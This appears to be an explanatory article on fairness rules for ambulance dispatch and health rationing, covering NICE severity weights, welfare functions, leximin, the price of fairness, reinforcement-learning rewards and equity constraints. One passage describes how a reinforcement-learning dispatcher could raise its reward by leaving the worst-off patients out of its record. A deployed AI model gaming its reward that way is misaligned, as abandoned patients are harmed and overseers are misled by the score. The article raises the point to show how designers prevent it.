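England already uses priority weights officially, though for medicines rather than ambulances. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. NICE counts all QALYs equally by default, but its committees can give them more weight if the treatment is for a severe condition.

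Severity here means the future health that patients lose despite current treatment. Let $Q_h$ be the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, and $Q_c$ the QALYs that patients can expect with current care. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, gives the two formulas:

$$\text{absolute shortfall} = Q_h - Q_c, \qquad \text{proportional shortfall} = \frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h}.$$

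| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.85 | below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

If the two shortfalls give different weights, the higher one applies. In Wailoo's worked example, patients are 62 years old on average and a third of them are women. Without the condition they could expect 11.96 QALYs, discounted at 3.5% a year, and with current care they can expect 6.03. They lose 5.93 QALYs, or 50%, so the weight stays at 1. People of that age have barely 12 QALYs to lose, so in practice they can qualify for a higher weight only through the proportional shortfall.

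NICE didn't design these weights for dispatch, but applying them to version B shows how much the definition of severity matters. Suppose all fifteen patients are 62 and their health scores would last for the rest of their lives. Without an ambulance, the severely injured lose 90% of their future health, so their weight is 1.2. Each one's gain counts as 0.24, less than the 0.3 that three lightly injured patients gain, so the crew still leaves the severely injured behind. Now suppose the injuries are the same but all fifteen patients are young enough to expect 20 QALYs. The severely injured lose 18, so their weight rises to 1.7. Each one's gain counts as 0.34, and the crew takes them first.

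The cut-offs also create jumps like those of a response-time target. A proportional shortfall of 0.94 has a weight of 1.2 and one of 0.95 has a weight of 1.7, so a slightly different estimate of current survival can raise a treatment's value by 42%. Shortfall estimates also depend on the values used to score people's health, and NICE adopted a new set in August 2026. With the new values for the general population and everything else fixed, the absolute shortfall in Wailoo's example rises from 5.93 to 6.66.

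NICE normally considers a treatment good value up to a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A weight of 1.7 raises that range to £42,500 to £59,500 per unweighted QALY. The money has to come from other patients' care. NICE acknowledges this in its manual by asking for each treatment's net effect on the population's health, with and without the weight, and it allows a committee to recommend a treatment even if the unweighted effect is negative. An ambulance service could likewise report the total health gain of its plans with and without priority weights, to show how much health other patients lose because of the priority.

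Companies have a reason to claim a higher weight when it is worth money. The conference abstract *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* (2026) reports that committees accepted a higher weight for at least one comparison in 39 of 41 appraisals. Companies claimed the top weight in 18 of them and got it in full in ten. One committee accepted a weight of 1.2 although the condition didn't meet the formal criteria. In dispatch, the corresponding risk is that callers learn which symptoms bring an ambulance sooner.

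The size of the weights depends a good deal on budgets. They replaced an older rule that favoured treatments extending life near its end, and a paper for NICE's *Board meeting* reports that the average weight under the new rule has been very similar to the average under the old one. NICE planned an investigation if the average fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. The public might not choose the same weights. In *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, a survey with 990 complete responses, the value people put on a health gain rose with the patient's shortfall and levelled off beyond a proportional shortfall of 65%. NICE adds no weight for proportional shortfall until it reaches 85%. In 2025 NICE held workshops on the subject with 23 members of the public, and it is using the findings to prepare a survey of a large representative sample.

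### From the sum to maximin

A fixed weight stays the same however much a patient improves. A welfare function can instead make each further gain count for less as the patient's health rises. Economists call the standard family of such functions isoelastic, and engineers who divide up network capacity call it alpha-fair. With $u_i$ as patient $i$'s health score after the plan,

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_i \ln u_i.$$

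At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain sum. At $\alpha = 1$ it ranks plans by the product of everyone's scores, which economists call Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches maximin, which makes the worst-off person's score as high as possible. Between these extremes, a very small gain for person $i$ counts in proportion to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, a small gain for someone with a score of 0.1 counts nine times as much as the same gain for someone with a score of 0.9, and at $\alpha = 2$ it counts 81 times as much.

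In version B, treatment raises a severely injured patient from 0.1 to 0.3 and a lightly injured one from 0.9 to 1.0. The table converts $\alpha$ into a number a medical director could discuss.

| $\alpha$ | Lightly injured patients whose treatment is worth as much as treating one severely injured patient |
|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.99 |
| 0.26 | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 10.4 |
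| 2 | 60 |
| no limit (maximin) | no number is enough |

An hour of ambulance time is enough for three lightly injured patients or one severely injured patient, so the choice switches where the right-hand column passes 3, between $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.26$. The switch is still all or nothing, because the three severely injured patients are identical and each exchange changes the score by the same amount. A curved function gradually changes the value of each gain in one patient's health, but it doesn't make the software divide places between the groups.

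Nash welfare ($\alpha = 1$), which people sometimes describe as a moderate compromise, gives extreme results when scores are near zero. Suppose the score is based on each patient's chance of survival. Raising one patient's chance from 0.1% to 1% adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ to the total, while raising three other patients' chances from 50% to 100% adds only $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. Maximising Nash welfare would therefore sacrifice 1.5 expected lives to gain 0.009. If any patient's chance is exactly zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, so a plan with one unavoidable death scores the same as a plan with ten. A service that uses $\alpha \ge 1$ has to set a minimum score well above zero, and its choice of minimum will influence how plans are ranked.

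### What maximin and leximin can't repair

In version B, maximin selects the plan that treats all three severely injured patients, because only that plan raises the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.3. But maximin depends only on the lowest score. If the ambulance had 120 minutes instead of 240, the crew could treat at most two of these patients and the third would stay at 0.1, so maximin would rank treating two no higher than treating no one.

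Leximin solves this problem by sorting each plan's scores from lowest to highest, comparing the lowest, and moving to the next whenever there is a tie. With 120 minutes, the plan that treats two severely injured patients has one score of 0.1 and the idle plan has three, so leximin ranks the treatment plan higher because its second-lowest score is higher. With 240 minutes, the best plan under leximin also treats three lightly injured patients in the last hour, which maximin does not require.

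Leximin, the most egalitarian rule in common use, gives absolute priority to the worst off, but whether it rescues the severely injured depends on how outcomes are measured. Suppose the service records only a 1 for each patient it served and a 0 for each it did not. Listed from worst off to best off, the plan that serves twelve lightly injured patients gives three zeros followed by twelve ones. The plan that includes all three severely injured patients gives nine zeros followed by six ones. The lists first differ in the fourth place, where the plan for the lightly injured has the higher value. Leximin therefore picks that plan, as the throughput objective does.

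No other welfare function would do better with this measure, as long as it treats patients alike and rises with each additional patient served. Its score can depend only on how many patients are served, so the plan that serves the most scores highest. The record contains nothing that distinguishes a crushed pelvis from a sprained wrist. The service has to add that difference, either in the measure or through weights that treat the two groups differently. A paper that uses a leximin or Nash objective may therefore offer the severely injured no protection, and a reader should look at the measure before the name of the rule.

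### Patients who can barely be helped

The standard complaint against maximin is that it can devote all resources to someone who gains almost nothing. Suppose a crew's whole shift of care would raise a woman's health score from 0.02 to 0.03, or a man's from 0.5 to 0.9. Maximin and leximin would both send the crew to her, even if the crew could help fifty such men instead.

Hooker and Williams (2012), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, answer this by limiting how far the priority reaches. Their rule follows maximin while people's scores are close together and becomes progressively more like a sum when they are far apart. The planner chooses a gap, $\Delta$, and the score of a plan is

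$$W = u_{\min} + \sum_{\text{others}} \max(u_i,\; u_{\min} + \Delta).$$

The rule counts everyone less than $\Delta$ above the worst-off patient as if they were exactly $\Delta$ above her. Small gains to these people therefore add nothing to the total, and the software can raise the scores counted for them only by helping her. Anyone further ahead counts at their actual score, so their gains count in full. At $\Delta = 0$ the rule is the plain sum of scores, and with a very large $\Delta$ it is maximin.

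With $\Delta = 0.7$, helping the woman gives $0.03 + 0.73 = 0.76$ and helping the man gives $0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92$, so the crew goes to him. In version B, the plan that treats all three severely injured patients scores 14.3 and the plan that leaves them out scores 13.7, so the crew takes the severely injured. The switch to this plan comes at a $\Delta$ of about 0.63. Setting $\Delta$ to 0.7 therefore gives the answer many people would want in both cases, which neither the sum nor maximin does.

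The rule also ignores some benefits. With $\Delta = 0.7$, once the three severely injured patients have reached 0.3, treating lightly injured patients in the last hour adds nothing, because even a score of 1.0 is no more than 0.7 above the minimum. The software might leave the crew idle unless someone adds a tie-breaker. Another uncomfortable implication is that the woman loses her priority because others are so far ahead of her. Under this rule, a service that had neglected her for years would owe her less than one that had kept her close to everybody else.

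### The price of fairness

How much a service loses by being fair depends on which total it measures. In the shift example, serving all three severely injured patients reduces the patient count by 50%, but it reduces the health gain by only 25% in version B and not at all in version A. A critic who cites the 50% figure assumes that the patient count is what matters, which is the assumption in dispute.

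Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, proved how high the price can go in general. They assume that each of $n$ people could get the same maximum benefit if the planner cared about nobody else, and that the planner can divide benefits finely. A lottery between plans has the same effect if people care about their expected benefit. The price is then at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n} \ \text{ for Nash welfare}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for maximin.}$$

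| People | Highest price, Nash welfare | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 15 | 55% | 77% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

An example shows how maximin can reduce the total so much. Eight patients live in one street, and a crew can treat all eight in a shift. Seven others live so far apart that each would take a whole shift. Maximizing the sum means always sending the crew to the street, which helps eight people. Maximin gives everyone an equal chance of treatment by picking one of eight destinations at random, either the street or one of the seven remote homes. The crew then goes to the street an eighth of the time and helps $8/8 + 7/8 = 1.875$ people per shift on average. This is 77% below the best total, which is exactly the limit in the table.

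Nash welfare gives the street a chance of 8 in 15 and each remote patient a chance of 1 in 15. This is equivalent to giving each of the fifteen patients an equal chance of getting the ambulance and letting the neighbours pool theirs. The crew helps 4.7 people on average, 41% below the best total. This lottery may look like the fairest of the three arrangements to someone who thinks the number of people helped should matter but shouldn't be the only consideration.

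These limits describe the worst case, and an ordinary city should usually do better. They grow with the number of people, so a pilot with a few districts provides little evidence about a fairness rule applied to thousands of individual patients. They measure how much of the total a planner may lose by spreading benefits, regardless of severity, and apply even when all the patients are equally ill.

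### Taking turns

A planner can sometimes make ambulance coverage fairer with little loss of total coverage. In *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, Jagtenberg and Mason (2020) observe that a coverage model usually has one best arrangement of ambulances but several that are nearly as good. These can cover quite different regions, so using one of them permanently leaves some people out almost arbitrarily. The paper proposes dividing time between several good arrangements, with an optimiser choosing the fraction of time for each to maximise Nash welfare. Jagtenberg and Mason tested this by simulation in a case study of a Dutch ambulance provider and compared the result with the plan that maximises coverage.

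The earlier example, with a town making 800 calls a year and two villages making 100 each, shows why this can work. With two ambulances, the basic coverage model puts one in the town and one in either village, covering 90% of calls either way. Software might choose between the villages by their order in a data file. If the second ambulance alternates between them, coverage stays at 90% and each village has cover half the time. Maximizing Nash welfare leads to this arrangement, because permanently leaving one village uncovered would make the product zero. The example assumes that moving the ambulance takes no time and that residents benefit in proportion to the time they have cover.

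With only one ambulance, taking turns lowers average coverage. If every call counts as one person in the product, the ambulance spends 80% of its time in the town and 10% in each village, and average coverage falls from 80% to 66%. If each place counts as one, it spends a third of its time in each and coverage falls to 33%. The same welfare function thus gives very different plans depending on what counts as a unit. Applying Nash welfare to "regions" is a choice that strongly favours small ones.

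*Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues, 2021) studies turn-taking in general and applies it to placing ambulances in a city. In one example, a single resource is worth 2 to one person and 1 to another. The result is unequal on any one day, but if the second person gets the resource on two days out of three, both average 2/3 a day. This lowers the average daily total by a third, from the 2 achieved by always giving the resource to the first person to 4/3.

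They prove that taking turns improves nothing when the planner can already divide the resource finely and benefits are proportional to shares. It helps when the resource can't be divided finely, as with ambulances. They also point out that giving nobody anything is perfectly equal, so they let the planner limit how inefficient each day's arrangement may be. A tight limit can rule out equality. In the two-person example, every day that the second person gets the resource is as inefficient as a day can be.

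### Long-run averages in reinforcement learning

Taking turns is a reasonable way to share ambulance cover between two villages, because the people who lack cover on Monday are mostly the same people who have it on Tuesday, but it is a poor way to treat two patients. This difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a designer can apply a welfare function either to long-run averages or to the results of each shift.

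Suppose each shift brings two severely injured patients, one in the north and one in the south. Without treatment, each has a health score of 0.2. A crew can treat one patient fully, which raises that patient's score to 0.8, or give both quick treatment, which raises each score to 0.45.

| Policy | Scores in one shift | Long-run averages | Lowest long-run average | Average lowest score within a shift |
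|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between north and south | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Treat both quickly | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under maximin, alternating scores higher when the rule is applied to long-run averages, but treating both scores higher when it is applied within each shift. Nash welfare gives the same rankings, with products of 0.25 for alternating and 0.20 for treating both in the long run, and 0.16 and 0.20 within a shift. The designer is choosing between $W(\mathbb{E}[u])$ and $\mathbb{E}[W(u)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many shifts. For any of the welfare functions above, the long-run version gives the same policy at least as high a score, because it ignores inequalities that cancel out over time. An agent could earn a perfect fairness score even if every shift left someone without help. If each patient needs an ambulance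 only once in a lifetime, no patient actually receives the average of 0.5.

The version within each shift is also easier to program with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement-learning algorithms add up rewards, and the alpha-fair functions add up over patients, so the simulator can add each patient's term to the reward when that patient's case ends. Maximin can't be split up this way, because the value of helping one patient depends on who else is worse off. Fairness between long-run averages has a similar problem, since the best next decision depends on what each district has already received, so the agent needs a running record of it.

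However, an agent rewarded with each patient's term can raise its score by leaving out the worst off, if it can drop patients from its list. When health scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 1 or more, every term is zero or negative. A patient who never enters the record contributes zero, which is as much as a patient in perfect health under Nash welfare and more than any patient at $\alpha = 2$. To prevent this, the simulator has to record a term for every caller, including those whom no crew ever reaches. Alternatively, the designer can reward the improvement over what would have happened without help, so that an abandoned patient adds nothing to the reward.

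Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, trained an agent to decide which hospital patients get a ventilator when there aren't enough. A patient who survives earns 1 point and a patient who dies costs 1. Each ventilator in use costs a small amount, and a fairness penalty compares two sets of shares. If $p_k$ is the share of ethnic group $k$ among all patients who needed a ventilator so far, and $q_k$ its share among those who got one, the penalty is

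$$\lambda \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The penalty is zero when each group's share of ventilators matches its share of patients. If a group makes up 20% of patients but gets 10% of the ventilators, and everyone else forms a second group, the penalty is $0.044\lambda$ a day. Saving a patient who would have died is worth 2 points, so a small $\lambda$ would give the fairness term almost no influence. The agent's input includes the running counts for each group because fairness depends on past decisions.

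Li and colleagues report fewer excess deaths and a more equal distribution than under existing protocols, in simulations built from real patients' records. Severity affects allocation only through the chance of survival. In their main model, everyone who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one dies, so all patients are equally badly off without it and the agent gains most by treating those most likely to recover. The fairness penalty compares groups, so it doesn't depend on which members of a group get the ventilators. It can correct a bias against Black patients, but it gives the sickest patient in any group no extra priority.

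Adding a fairness term to the reward may slow a system only slightly. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained agents to sort complaints about buildings in New York, such as broken boilers or unsafe scaffolding. They added a reward for serving neighbourhoods equally and reported a 4% to 7% loss of speed. The setting is very different from emergency medicine, but the fairness term has a weakness that would also affect ambulance dispatch. It divides urgent responses by complaints. Some neighbourhoods in the city report the same kind of problem three times as fast as others, so a place where people rarely complain can look well served.

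### What OPTIC-ER's equity reward contains

Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, presents a reinforcement-learning dispatcher for Rivers State in Nigeria, where emergency facilities cluster around the city of Port Harcourt and the rural north has few. The paper describes its reward as one that encourages both speed and equity. If the agent sends help from facility $j$ to incident $i$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - c\,(t_{ij} - t_i^*),$$

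where $t_{ij}$ is the travel time, $t_i^*$ the travel time from the fastest suitable facility, and $c$ the penalty per minute of avoidable delay.

Suppose the fastest facility is 5 minutes from a patient in the city and 60 minutes from a patient in a village. Choosing the fastest facility gives the full reward of 1 in both cases, so the 55-minute gap between them doesn't affect the reward. Choosing one that is ten minutes slower lowers the reward by the same amount in both places. This is equal treatment of a kind, since the agent has the same incentive to avoid delay for both patients. But an agent that simply minimised travel time would have the same incentive. No dispatch decision can change $t_i^*$, so subtracting it doesn't affect which choice is best. Tonwe contrasts the reward with one that only makes a service fast on average, yet maximising the total reward over all incidents gives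 the same decisions as minimising average travel time.

The agent distinguishes healthcare, fire, security and transport incidents but not their severity, so a cardiac arrest and a sprained ankle both count simply as healthcare. The simulation also gives every facility unlimited capacity, so helping one patient never delays another. Tonwe acknowledges this assumption and plans to add limited capacity later. Until then, the model can't reproduce the problem of leaving the severely injured until last or show how to avoid it.

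In the tests, the agent chose the fastest facility every time, whereas a rule that sends help from the nearest facility chose the fastest in 62.94% of cases and lost 17.37 minutes on average. The comparison shows the value of using travel times on real roads, but it shows little about learning, because the agent's input already includes how much slower each facility is than the fastest, and a program that picked the smallest number in that list would do equally well. The perfect score on new cases covers only the 197 of 500 test incidents that the paper calls solvable. The others apparently had no suitable facility that the road data connected to them. Some of these gaps may be errors in the map, where Tonwe found disconnected roads. If the gaps are real, the score leaves out the people who are worst off in the state, those whom no facility can reach.

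The planning tool that comes with the dispatcher is the part of the system that could reduce inequality. It maps poorly served areas and proposes sites for new facilities. In the model, one additional healthcare facility in the Khana area would cut the average response time there from 18.96 minutes to 5.25, which would narrow a gap between places. To give priority to severe injuries as well, the reward would need to include an estimate of each patient's health with and without prompt help, and the simulator would need to include periods when there are more patients than ambulances.

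## Constraints and strict orders of priority

With a priority weight, enough benefit to lightly injured patients can always outweigh the rescue of a severely injured one. A constraint prevents this, because the software rejects any plan that violates it, whatever the plan's score. A lexicographic order ranks goals and uses a lower goal only to choose between plans that do equally well on the higher one. Constraints and lexicographic orders protect patients more firmly than a weight does, but only in the respects they cover, and both can fail when there are too few ambulances.

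### A requirement to serve the severely injured

In the shift example, suppose the service still counts patients but requires the crew to serve all three of the severely injured. The best plan then serves those three and three of the lightly injured, so the total falls from 12 to 6. A weight of 4 led to the same plan, but it stopped working once longer hospital queues made each severe job take 90 minutes. The constraint rules out skipping a severely injured patient, however many lightly injured patients the crew could serve instead.

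The requirement doesn't include time. If the crew treats the three lightly injured patients first, the severely injured reach hospital after 120, 180 and 240 minutes. If it takes the severely injured first, they arrive after 60, 120 and 180. Both plans score 6, so the software might choose between them by the order of names in a file. If the service asked for the lowest average time instead of the highest count, the software would put the lightly injured first, because doing short jobs first gives the lowest average.

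A second constraint, that every severely injured patient must be in hospital within 180 minutes, means that the severely injured must be served first. It doesn't reduce the number of patients served, but the three lightly injured ones now finish after 200, 220 and 240 minutes instead of 20, 40 and 60.

### Minimum service, maximum waits, averages and percentiles

Suppose nine patients wait 5 minutes each and a tenth patient waits 105 minutes. The mean wait is (9 × 5 + 105) / 10 = 15 minutes. Several constraints that seem to protect patients would allow the 105-minute wait.

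| Constraint | Met? |
|---|---|
| Every patient gets an ambulance | yes |
| Mean wait of at most 15 minutes | yes |
| 90% of patients wait at most 15 minutes | yes |
| Nobody waits more than 60 minutes | no |
| Minutes beyond the first 15 average at most 2 per patient | no (the average is 9) |

If only the tenth patient is severely injured, averaging over severe injuries alone would expose the problem, because that average is 105 minutes.

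A percentile constraint, such as England's 15-minute limit for 90% of the most urgent calls, also doesn't specify who falls into the remaining tenth. An optimiser that maximises a patient count will fill that tenth with whoever takes the most ambulance time, so the constraint doesn't protect the people who are hardest to reach. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021), a review of where to put hospitals and ambulance stations, finds the same weakness in coverage models. The remedies it lists include integrated chance constraints, which limit the expected size of a shortfall as well as its frequency. The last row of the table shows a simple version of such a constraint.

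A minimum-service constraint guarantees each group a share of the service. Gupta, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Equity-Aware Ambulance Dispatch after Earthquakes*, a conference poster, tested one in a model of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in the county around Memphis, Tennessee. The earthquake injures 3,618 people in 201 zones and leaves eight hospitals working. The objective adds up the patients whom ambulances take to hospital over twelve hours, each weighted by a survival estimate that falls with time. The constraint for every zone $z$ is

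$$\frac{\text{patients taken to hospital from } z}{\text{casualties in } z} \ge \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ at about 18%.

When ambulances went to nearby patients, 79 zones got service for fewer than 1% of their casualties, and with the constraint none did. But the number of zones below 20% rose slightly, from 95 to 100, because the optimiser raised neglected zones only to about 18%. The constraint also pools all triage categories, so the optimiser could meet it in a zone by serving only lightly injured patients, and only the survival weights in the objective discourage this.

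The poster claims that fairness and survival reinforce each other here, since the survival score per patient was 5.09 with the constraint and 5.03 under the proximity rule. This comparison can't support the claim, because adding a constraint never raises the best attainable value of an objective. The poster compares the constrained optimiser only with simpler dispatch rules, so the optimiser itself may well account for the improvement. Measuring the constraint's effect on survival would require running the same optimiser with and without it. The protection also held only approximately, as the worst-served zone got 17.4% in the main results and 16.4% on average over 20 random versions of the disaster.

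### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best score would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. In the shift example, suppose the crew must serve at least $r$ severely injured patients. The best total is then $12 - 2r$, so each required patient lowers the best total by two points and the shadow price is 2.

Adding this price to the one point a severely injured patient already earns gives a weight of three. At that weight all four plans tie, as in the table of weights, so the price is exactly how much extra a severely injured patient must count for before meeting the constraint no longer lowers the software's score. The price changes with the circumstances.

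| Time available | Length of a severe job | Shadow price | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 min | 60 min | 2 | 3 |
| 240 min | 90 min | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 420 min | 60 min | 0 | 1 |

With 420 minutes, the crew can help everybody, so the constraint doesn't reduce the number of patients helped. If each severely injured patient takes 90 minutes, helping one means leaving out 4.5 others on average, and the equivalent weight rises to match. A constraint therefore acts like a weight that adjusts automatically, whereas a manager would have to keep updating a fixed weight by hand. The match is only approximate when there are few patients, because the crew must serve a whole number of them.

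The adjustment has no upper limit. If one injured climber takes a crew eight hours, the constraint still requires sending the crew up the mountain, although it could have treated 24 people with minor injuries in that time. That may be right, but somebody should consider what is given up before accepting it. *Learning to be fair* objects that fixed fairness rules ignore their own consequences. Its example is a programme that pays for people's rides to court, where a rule of equal spending across groups would typically mean fewer rides overall and more missed hearings. A service that calculates shadow prices at least knows how much its rule gives up, although the calculation doesn't show whether the rule is worth it.

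Replacing a difficult constraint with a penalty for violating it, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation, also makes large problems easier to solve. *Near-Optimal Dispatch Policies for Emergency Medical Services* uses this technique to derive a simple rule for choosing an ambulance as each call arrives, with the aim of keeping the average cost across the whole system low.

### Equity constraints in a dispatch model

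The plans so far covered a known list of patients. In ordinary service, calls keep arriving, so a constraint has to apply to a policy's long-run results. McLay and Mayorga (2013) applied constraints this way in *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity*, using a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the decision taken.

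Albert (2022), in *A mixed-integer programming model for identifying intuitive ambulance dispatching policies*, gives the full mathematics of such a model (McLay now publishes under the name Albert). The state $s$ records where each ambulance is busy, or that it is free. A call of type $w$, which combines a location with a triage level, arrives at random, and the dispatcher picks a free ambulance $j$. The reward $r(s,w,j)$ is typically 1 if the ambulance arrives within a limit such as nine minutes and 0 otherwise. The unknowns, $y(s,w,j)$, are the shares of time in which the system is in state $s$, a call of type $w$ has come in and the dispatcher sends ambulance $j$. The task is to find

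$$\max \sum_{s,w,j} r(s,w,j)\, y(s,w,j)$$

under three conditions: the shares add up to 1, none is negative, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. Everything here is a plain sum, which makes this a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves reliably.

It also makes equity constraints easy to add, because the long-run averages that matter to patients and crews are sums of the same $y$. Suppose a service wants to reach at least 80% of the red calls from a certain village in time. With $w$ as the type "red call from the village", it adds

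$$\sum_{s,j} r(s,w,j)\, y(s,w,j) \;\ge\; 0.8 \sum_{s,j} y(s,w,j).$$

The left side is the rate of red village calls that an ambulance reaches in time, and the right side is 80% of the rate at which such calls occur. A limit on the share of time an ambulance may be busy is just as simple to write.

McLay and Mayorga added four types of equity constraint based on decision analysis and social science. Two concern fairness between patients, and two concern fairness between ambulances and their crews. They applied the model to an example ambulance system to compare how these constraints change the dispatch policy.

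No such constraint can increase the average reward, and whether it helps the severely injured depends on its wording. The village constraint above helps them because it names red calls. If it covered all village calls, the optimiser could meet it by reaching minor injuries, such as sprained wrists, more quickly. A constraint that evens out crews' workloads can harm patients. Suppose ambulance A answers 70 calls a week and ambulance B answers 30, and the service gives B 20 of A's calls, each of which takes B ten minutes longer to reach. The average wait across the 100 calls rises by two minutes, and if the 20 calls include cardiac arrests, somebody may die as a result. David Rea, a researcher quoted in Lehigh University's *Automating Fairness*, warns against sending ambulances many extra miles for a slightly more even workload. Crew fairness still deserves some place in the model, since exhausted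 crews are bad for patients too.

Equity constraints can also conflict with each other. In *Equity-constrained dispatching models for emergency medical services*, V.K. and Roy (2017) extended McLay and Mayorga's work with a simulation that used four constraints, again two for patients and two for providers. They found that at most three could hold at once. A Markov decision process policy served more patients than a policy that took the best immediate reward. *Equity Constrained Dispatching Model of Emergency Medical Services*, the published code, describes the latter policy as a rule based on proximity. Serving more patients doesn't by itself show that the severely injured did better.

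In Albert's version of the model, calls that arrive when every ambulance is busy are "lost", meaning that others, such as a fire crew, have to deal with them. Because no patient ever queues, the model can't reproduce a severely injured man waiting behind a succession of minor cases. It can only show that the nearest ambulance was away. Another limitation is that the number of ambulance states grows quickly, from $5^4 = 625$ with four ambulances and four locations to about 26 billion with ten of each.

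A constrained model may also have no single best decision for each situation. Suppose one dispatch rule reaches 75% of red village calls in time and another reaches all of them but leaves the town worse off. The least harmful way to reach exactly 80% is to use the second rule a fifth of the time, at random. Two identical callers in identical circumstances could then get different ambulances, which a dispatcher would struggle to explain to a family. Albert therefore restricts the choice to priority lists, which give each type of call a fixed order of ambulances to try. In her examples, the lists perform almost as well as the best unrestricted policy and better than common rules of thumb.

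### Using the slack in less urgent calls

*Reserved Optimisation*, a paper by Konda, Ghosh and Varakantham from a 2018 conference on automated planning, reports that fewer than 20% of calls in many cities are extremely serious. The other patients can often wait a little longer. If 97% of them currently get an ambulance within 13 minutes and the service has promised only 90%, it could use some of that slack for the most urgent calls.

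Konda and colleagues' model maximises the number of priority 1 calls that an ambulance reaches within a time limit. For lower priorities, it imposes percentile constraints, such as reaching 90% of calls within 13 minutes. It uses past calls to decide how many ambulances to put at each base on each weekday, and which base should serve which call. Konda and colleagues then tried two ways of turning the result into a dispatch rule.

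The first rule uses the pattern in the optimised plan. It finds the base that handles the most urgent calls at that time of day. The rule then doesn't send that base's last free ambulance to a less urgent patient if another nearby base can meet the limit. The second rule reserves some ambulances for priority 1. An urgent patient gets the nearest free ambulance, reserved or not, and everyone else gets the nearest free one that isn't reserved.

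Konda and colleagues fitted both versions to three months of calls, tested them on the next three, and compared them with an earlier model that treated all calls alike. Ambulances reached 2% more priority 1 calls in time under the first rule and 6% more under the simpler one with reserved ambulances. The researchers think the simpler rule did better because urgent calls are rare and hard to predict, so detailed patterns from the past are a poor guide. Less urgent patients waited longer than under the earlier model, but with reserved ambulances their average waits stayed well within the limits. Reserving more ambulances sped up responses to urgent calls but eventually pushed waits for lower-priority calls past their limits. The paper describes its data as real in one place and simulated in another, so these gains need confirmation from a working service.

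The constraints applied to past calls and couldn't guarantee anything about future ones. To leave a margin, the researchers planned with tighter limits than the ones they wanted to meet, and chose the tighter limits by experiment.

The planning model treats the limits for less urgent patients as constraints, but speed for priority 1 patients only as the objective. When ambulances run short, the optimiser must therefore meet those limits first and can use only what remains for the most urgent calls. Like the English target, the objective gives no credit for reaching an urgent call after the time limit. The dispatch rules partly compensate by always sending the nearest free ambulance to an urgent caller, but the ambulances may be waiting in the wrong places. A service that wants the opposite order should make speed for the severely injured the constraint and speed for the others the objective.

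### Lexicographic order and the large constant

A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which sorts words by the second letter only when the first letters match. For the shift example, a service might rank three goals: serve as many of the severely injured as possible, get them to hospital as early as possible, and then serve as many of the lightly injured as possible. Under this ranking, the best plan is to take the severely injured first, with arrivals after 60, 120 and 180 minutes, and then serve three of the lightly injured in the last hour.

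The direct way to compute this is to optimise one goal at a time. The software optimises the first goal alone and finds that the ambulances can serve at most three severely injured patients. It then adds serving three such patients as a constraint and optimises the second goal. Finally, it adds that result as another constraint and optimises the third goal.

Programmers often prefer a single formula. They multiply the higher goal by a constant so large that the lower goal can never make up for it, as Aringhieri and colleagues did in their disaster model. With two goals in the shift example, the score could be

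$$M \times (\text{severely injured served}) + (\text{lightly injured served}).$$

There are twelve lightly injured patients, so $M = 13$ is large enough to keep the order of priority strict. If the same software later handles a train crash with 200 lightly injured patients, 13 may be too small, and the strict order becomes an ordinary weight without any warning. An engineer might therefore set $M$ to a million and never revisit it.

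A very large $M$ causes a different problem, because solvers usually stop once they have shown that a plan is within a small margin of the best score, say 0.01%. With $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, the best plan scores 3,000,003. A plan that rescues the three severely injured patients and then leaves the crew idle for an hour scores 3,000,000. This is well within the margin, so the solver may return it. With $M = 13$, the scores are 42 and 39, and the solver would continue.

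Solvers also allow tiny violations of their conditions, because they calculate with rounded numbers. A "yes or no" variable might come out as 0.00001. Multiplied by a million, this fraction of a patient is worth ten points, more than several real people with minor injuries. Adding goals makes the problem worse, since each needs another large factor. With four goals a million apart, the top one carries a factor of $10^{18}$. If 300 patients count at that level, the score is about $3 \times 10^{20}$, and standard 64-bit arithmetic can't register a change smaller than about 65,000 at that size. The lowest goal would then have no effect on the score. Solving in steps avoids the huge numbers but takes several runs.

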